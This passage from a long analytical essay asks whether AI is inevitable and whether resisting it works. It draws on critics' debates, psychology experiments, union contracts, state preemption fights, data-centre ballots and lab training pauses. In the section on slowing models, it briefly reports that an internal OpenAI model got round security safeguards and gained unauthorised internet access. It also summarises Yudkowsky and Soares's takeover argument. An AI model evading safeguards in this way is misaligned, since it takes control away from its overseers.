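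Barnett and colleagues admit that people may be able to delay AI or regulate its use, so they have to argue separately that delay would be wrong, because full automation promises cures and abundance. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable". In a rebuttal, the Cosmos Institute calls their view "technocalvinism" and objects that they use inevitability to excuse themselves for speeding up something harmful, much as Weizenbaum said people would. Jan Kulveit objects that they ignore the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together, though he grants that it is not very good at it now.

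### Preparing for something that might not happen

The Bentham's Bulldog review makes two logical objections to what Bender and Hanna write about alignment research. One is that doing this research does not require believing that AI is inevitable. A government can plan for an attack with biological weapons without believing that anyone will inevitably build them. This objection is correct, and Bender and Hanna are wrong to say that inevitability is built into the idea of alignment.

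Bender and Hanna's best answer is that people who plan for biological attacks are not usually racing to make the weapons, whereas much alignment research is done inside the companies that build AI systems and helps those companies release them. Some advocates of alignment research also argue from inevitability. Amodei's 2025 essay calls for one kind of alignment research, and in its first paragraph he compares AI's progress to a bus that nobody can stop. But by September 2026 he was making the case without that premise, arguing that companies should slow down to give alignment researchers the time they need.

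The reviewer also objects that undesirable things may be unavoidable. Some hatred will always exist, for example, and nobody thinks that makes it good. The objection succeeds if Bender and Hanna meant the undesirability of automation as evidence about what will happen. They could reply that large AI systems, unlike hatred, need investors, chips, electricity, planning permission and customers. Many people could therefore withhold something the builders need, and whether they do depends partly on whether they think the systems are worth having. A widely shared judgement that AI is undesirable could thus help make it avoidable. This would work only if the people who object control something the builders cannot get elsewhere, and competition between countries makes that much harder.

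Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fear powerful AI but firmly deny that it is inevitable. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional. They argue that nobody knows how to give a superhuman AI the goals its makers intend, and that such a system would pursue other goals and could defeat anyone in its way. They want governments to agree to halt its development everywhere.

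Yudkowsky and Soares accept only part of the premise that Bender attributes to both boosters and doomers. They agree that AI is real, decline to say when it will arrive, and reject the claim that it is inevitable. Mowshowitz (2026) also rejects inevitability. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he expects that if AI improves itself as fast as some estimates now suggest, everyone will probably die, but in the same passage he writes, "We could stop the labs. The labs could choose to stop."

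Bender and Hanna could still make a narrower complaint, that Yudkowsky and Soares leave individuals almost as little to do as AI's boosters would. If only a worldwide agreement can prevent disaster, a teacher who keeps a chatbot out of her classroom has done nothing to prevent it. The complaint is fair about where Yudkowsky and Soares put their emphasis. But teachers can also campaign for an agreement, and governments seldom sign treaties that nobody has campaigned for.

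### The pace of institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, identify a premise that boosters and doomers more plausibly share. They call it "technological determinism," the view that superintelligence would transform society by itself, whatever stood in its way. They write that many AI executives hold this view, and that so do some of the industry's strongest critics, who rely mainly on slowing AI's capabilities to keep people safe. The description fits Yudkowsky and Soares well, since they think that people can prevent superhuman AI, but that if anyone builds it, no law, profession or institution would limit what it did.

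Kapoor and colleagues chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable system and its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and organisational inertia. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves high on both axes. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI could be transformative in the way electricity was, without being a separate species.

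Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. A determinist says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic replies that new drugs must still go through clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the trials and ask whether regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. METR's researchers also asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Given the progress of the last two years, the gap may not last, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their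 evaluations as models improve. Their argument about institutions depends only partly on the gap, because a hospital can be slow to adopt even a brilliant system.

This position gives Bender and Hanna a reason they otherwise lack for denying that adoption is inevitable, one that doesn't weaken as the systems improve. The drawback for them is that Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions so that people can benefit from AI, and criticise resistance to self-driving cars and bans on AI legal advice. Obstacles can also delay adoption without anyone deciding whether it should happen. A hospital might adopt a tool after ten years of inertia without anyone having used that time to decide whether it should.

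### Whether disbelief disarms the critics

In Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* (2026), Dan Kagan-Kans reverses Bender and Hanna's political argument, saying that people who believe AI is fake stop preparing for it. They think they only have to expose the trick and wait for the bubble to burst. He traces the popular description of chatbots as "autocomplete" to Bender, who holds that a system trained only on the form of language cannot "in principle" learn meaning. No improvement in the systems can count against a claim of this kind, and Kagan-Kans thinks many readers have mistaken it for a finding about what the systems can do. He compares these readers to people who once dismissed global warming because carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere. In autumn 2025 the magazine *n+1* predicted that AI's progress would stall, a few weeks before three much stronger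 models came out.

This criticism is unfair to Bender and Hanna's politics. They ask for regulation, union contracts and proof before release that a system is harmless, and none of these depends on a bubble bursting. The criticism applies better to their reasons. A translators' union will be in trouble once machines can translate if it has bargained on the ground that they cannot, but not if it has bargained over who gets the savings.

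Catherine Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, mostly sides with Kagan-Kans, although her organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than forty left-leaning groups working on AI policy in California. She thinks the dispute over whether AI is really intelligent does not matter politically, because AI is already changing society. She worries that the left, having declared the technology unimportant, cannot address voters' concerns about their children, their relationships and what it means to be human.

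Brian Merchant, a technology journalist and historian of the Luddites, replied to Kagan-Kans in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He wrote that polls show Americans are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI. Local coalitions have blocked data centres, and the public cheered the actors and screenwriters who struck in 2023. Scepticism about AI has clearly not stopped people from resisting it. It is harder to say whether scepticism helped, because people can object to a data centre's electricity use just as well if the chatbots are brilliant. Bracy gives much of the credit to the industry's own conduct, and Merchant gives it some.

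Merchant's argument doesn't require AI to be useless. In Bateman and Merchant's *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (2026), a podcast episode from the Carnegie Endowment, he grants that AI can write code and describes how translation software in Japan lets visitors order ramen, something no tourist would have hired an interpreter to do. He thinks what matters about a machine has always been what managers can do with it. The wide frames that angered the Luddites let less skilled workers stitch stockings together from separate pieces. These stockings fell apart sooner, but they were cheap enough to ruin the people who made good ones. Kagan-Kans and the Bentham's Bulldog reviewer both think it incoherent to say that AI does poor work and also takes people's jobs. But both can be true if customers will accept something worse for less money, as they did with the stockings.

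Merchant says of inevitability, "I do think there are always alternatives available to us." In the Luddites' time, people proposed taxing machine-made cloth to support displaced workers, and he can imagine the machines being used in worker-controlled workshops. As a present-day model, he cites a contract won by the PEN Guild, a journalists' union. The contract requires management to give notice of any AI that would seriously affect members' work and to discuss it. He says management has broken the contract, but the union had somewhere to take its complaint. He accepts that the technology works and will spread to some extent, but denies that its owners alone must set the terms.

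Bender is less willing to compromise. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) call admitting the harms while still making room for responsible use an untenable middle ground. They acknowledge that people have unmet needs, but write that this does not show that a chatbot meets those needs or is worth the harm it does. Merchant's position is less likely to be undermined by the next improvement in AI, but Bender's takes more seriously the danger that accepting one use makes the next harder to refuse, as with plastic.

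Merchant struggles to answer the argument from competition between countries. When his host, Jon Bateman, asked about China, Merchant called the argument more than 90 percent specious. Pressed on the rest, he said that the United States was already using AI badly in its own wars, which may be true but does not answer Dafoe. Bateman also asked when workers had ever won the kind of say over a new technology that Merchant wants. Merchant mentioned the car factories of sixty or seventy years ago, with their good pensions and wages that could buy a house, but conceded that by and large "we have not gotten this right yet".

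## Whether the claim weakens resistance, and whether resistance works

Bender and Hanna's political argument depends on the psychological claim that people stop opposing AI once they believe it is coming regardless. Psychologists have tested a similar claim about traffic laws.

### What people do when they think an outcome is certain

Older research on rationalisation found that people who cannot change their situation come to see it more favourably, whereas older research on reactance found that people who lose a freedom want it more. In a 1966 experiment on reactance, for example, participants thought much more highly of a record once they learned that they could not choose it as a gift. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, suspected that people's response depended on how certain the restriction was.

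In their first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing else. A second group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students told that the new limits were certain liked them more, and students told that they were only likely liked them less. Only students who drove often showed these shifts, which were almost equal in size (standardised coefficients of 0.41 and −0.40).

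The second experiment, with 258 American adults, concerned a ban on using a phone while driving. Compared with people who read about no ban, those who read that the ban was certain said that phoning at the wheel mattered less to them. Those who read that officials might still vote it down said that phoning mattered more, and whether the chance of defeat was "quite small" or "reasonable" made no difference. Other participants read the same things about a ban in India, and their attitudes barely changed. This makes it unlikely that people simply took the government's certainty as a sign that the ban was a good idea.

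Laurin explains the pattern in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*. If she can do nothing about a restriction, she says, "I'm better off if I just give up", but if she has a chance of beating it, wanting the forbidden thing more will motivate her to fight.

This result gives Bender and Hanna's argument considerable support. The small step from "almost certain" to "certain" made the difference, which would explain why a seller gains by saying that AI is here to stay rather than that it will probably stay. It would also explain why Bender cares so much about keeping "no" as an option, even if few people use it. But the same result suggests that an inevitability claim will backfire with listeners who don't quite believe it. Some participants read that a government had already made its decision, whereas most people hear that AI is inevitable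 from companies with something to sell. A listener who distrusts those companies is more like the participants who read that officials might still vote the law down.

The experiments also measured attitudes just after people had read a few lines, not political action such as voting, striking or going to a meeting. The first experiment was small, and its results across all drivers were borderline. Rationalisation is also somewhat different from what Bender describes, because Laurin's participants came to like the restriction more, while Bender's resigned listener still dislikes AI but gives up anyway. Laurin and colleagues add that some restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalise, even when they are certain to take effect. AI might be one of these for someone about to lose a career.

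To test the claim's effect directly, researchers could tell employees at random that AI in their workplace was certain, very likely or undecided, and then count how many in each group signed a petition against it. Surveys are a poor substitute because, even if people who call AI inevitable oppose it less, the reason may be that people who like AI are more likely to believe it will succeed.

Whether the claim weakens resistance also depends on what people think is inevitable. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI, holds that humanity cannot avoid superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) but can slow it down, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group still wants to delay it until 2040. People who believe that something will come eventually can still fight over when it comes, and probably will if they think their efforts could change the date.

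### The writers' contract

Hollywood's film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023. According to Rutgers University, the settlement included rules on AI as well as minimum staffing for writers' rooms and payments for streamed work. The AI rules mostly concerned credit and pay. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2023), the studios agreed that AI cannot be a "writer" and that nothing it produces is "literary material", the contract's term for work that writers are paid and credited for. A studio therefore cannot have a chatbot write the first draft and then pay a human the lower fee for revising somebody else's script. Writers may use AI if the company consents, but the company cannot require them to. The company must also tell writers when material it gives them came from AI.

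The strike changed the terms on which studios use AI and let each writer refuse to use it in their own work. It did not affect what AI can do, and it left open whether anyone could train AI on the writers' scripts.

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) returned to that question in 2026 and won little. The new contract requires studios to notify the guild in writing if they license writers' work for training generative AI, and lets the guild ask to discuss the licence and payment, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers' guild vote in favour of new contract*. Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) calls payment a key demand that the union failed to win. Members still approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). They had other worries, and the president of the guild's western branch spoke of a shrinking industry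 and runaway healthcare costs.

The actors also settled without a strike. Their union's leaders say the deal protects members against synthetic performers (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*).

The writers' gains of 2023 survived a second negotiation three years later, when AI was much better. According to the WGA's summary of the deal, any 2023 provision that the new contract does not amend stays as it was, and the contract runs until May 2030. This is fairly good evidence that a union can keep terms it has already won, but weaker evidence that unions can keep up with AI, since the guild's rules on training only let it receive a letter and ask for a meeting. The four-year term protects the writers' gains for longer than usual, but it also fixes their terms while the systems change quickly.

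### The attempt to stop states from regulating AI

A legislature can set terms for everybody, not only for workers under a union contract. In the United States, the states have done most of the legislating on AI, and since 2025 federal politicians have tried several times to stop them. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

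Opposition also came from inside the industry, where Amodei publicly argued against the ban at the time. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him recalling the ban as an attempt to prevent state regulation without putting any federal law in its place.

The Trump administration then tried to override state AI laws without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the steps. In December 2025, an executive order created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission invited comments on a proposed statement that federal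 rules override state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, responded that neither the president nor the commission can override state law.

Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 act. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC says the replacement drops many of the act's safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the main reason for the change, since legislators had amended the act before. If they were, Colorado gave in to a challenge it might have defeated, which is the kind of surrender Bender and Hanna warn about.

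In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a bill to override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). House committees approved eleven AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan also sponsor, is narrower than the administration's efforts. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents, but states could still make rules for businesses that use AI. On 19 November Trahan went further and proposed that any state law more protective than the federal one should stand. Democrats take control of the House in January.

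At the end of November 2026, no federal statute overrode the states' AI laws, and states could still pass new ones. The Senate's vote set no terms for AI, but it preserved the states' power to set them. Others' efforts to remove this power are some evidence that the terms are not inevitable, because there would be no need to forbid states from changing the terms if they were unable to do so.

### The data-centre ballots

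On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) reports that the industry lost all but one. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four communities there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five banned all data centres. A Wisconsin community will require voters' approval for any development that costs more than $450 million.

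These votes were often landslides. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) counts thirteen states that held them and reports that several Ohio measures passed with more than 70 percent of the vote. An affiliate of Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spent heavily in the state.

Voters complained about water, noise and pressure on the electricity grid, so the results were not a vote on AI itself. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, points to anger over utility bills and pollution, and to a years-long fight by Black environmental organisers. People who vote against a data centre can still use chatbots, so the votes had no direct effect on adoption.

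They did change the terms, because people in these places now have a say over what companies build near them and who pays for it. They have probably had little effect on capability so far. Some of the measures were only advisory, a company that cannot build in one town can look for another, and Ohio and Illinois each already have more than 200 operating data centres. Statewide limits would matter more, since training large models takes enormous computing power. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause on construction.

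Ruddock notes that some communities were rejecting a project already under way, while others voted in advance after seeing what had happened to their neighbours. The second group refused while it was still easy to do so, as Bender recommends in her comparison to plastic.

The ballots also offer evidence on whether the claim discourages resistance. A poll in October found 71 percent of Ohioans in favour of a temporary ban on new data centres, after years in which executives had been calling AI unstoppable. Either these people did not believe the message or it did not discourage them. The message may still have weakened opposition overall or provoked some of it, but the polls and ballots cannot show whether it did either.

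### Slowing the models themselves

The companies that train the most capable models have more direct control over capability than any voter, and two of them used it to delay training in autumn 2026. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a paragraph in which he calls the delay "very substantial" for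 a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project put the delay into its computer model of AI progress. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate.

This figure is the change in a forecast date when one company postpones one stage of training for one model and continues the rest of its research. It is not the length of the pause or a measurement of anything that has happened. Anthropic's staff could keep running experiments and using the company's existing models to help with them, so they will still learn much of what they would have learned by January.

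Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect. He estimates that if the company kept it up while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, for the whole industry. Using the same model of progress, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. That is longer than the wait itself, presumably because the wait recurs with each new model, but far less than the extra "year or two" that Amodei had hoped might be gained by slowing down. They say this is because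 researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

We can't infer much from this about what a joint pause would do. When one company stops, its rivals can continue, and the arrival of dangerous capabilities depends on whichever company reaches them first. If every company stopped pretraining and the research around it for six weeks, no other company would make that progress in the meantime, and the delay would be about six weeks. The small figure for Anthropic's pause is a reason to think that slowing AI takes coordination and a halt to more than one kind of work. Lifland draws that conclusion and wants AI research paused as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

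China is the hardest problem for resistance. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, so the United States could not do it alone without losing its lead. Dafoe's mechanism of competition applies with some force here. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. A later pause cannot remove copies of a model that has already been released, and customers who cannot get a better American model can use it instead. But a school can refuse a free model as easily as an expensive one, and a state can regulate how businesses use either.

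### Earlier cases of restraint

People have sometimes rejected technologies that were feasible and would have benefited someone. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, listed several examples in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022).

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that spliced genes from different organisms. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The pause was short and the technology went ahead, so the biologists changed the conditions under which the work was done but had little effect on what the technology could do. As with Anthropic's delay, the people doing the work stopped voluntarily. But the biologists were a fairly small community that relied heavily on public grants, and they had no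 investors waiting for a return.

Restraint lasted much longer for vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. From the 1970s to the 2000s, an American regulation blocked human trials of them because of safety fears. The case shows that a government can hold back something valuable for decades, and that restraint can do great harm. It is weaker evidence about AI, because no country gained a military or commercial advantage over the United States by making the vaccine first.

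Editing the genes of human embryos is a closer parallel on the question of rivalry. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped create the first gene-edited babies. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, even though China could have treated his work as a lead over the West and might one day have gained from it. No treaty obliged China to punish him. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 bars heritable changes to the human genome, but China is not a party to it, and no worldwide treaty exists.

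That gain would take a generation to appear, whereas a company can profit from a better AI model within weeks, so the temptation to abandon shared restraint is much greater with AI. But AI may be easier to police, because an embryologist can work unnoticed in a small clinic, while training a leading model takes data centres that draw as much electricity as a town, which inspectors could find.
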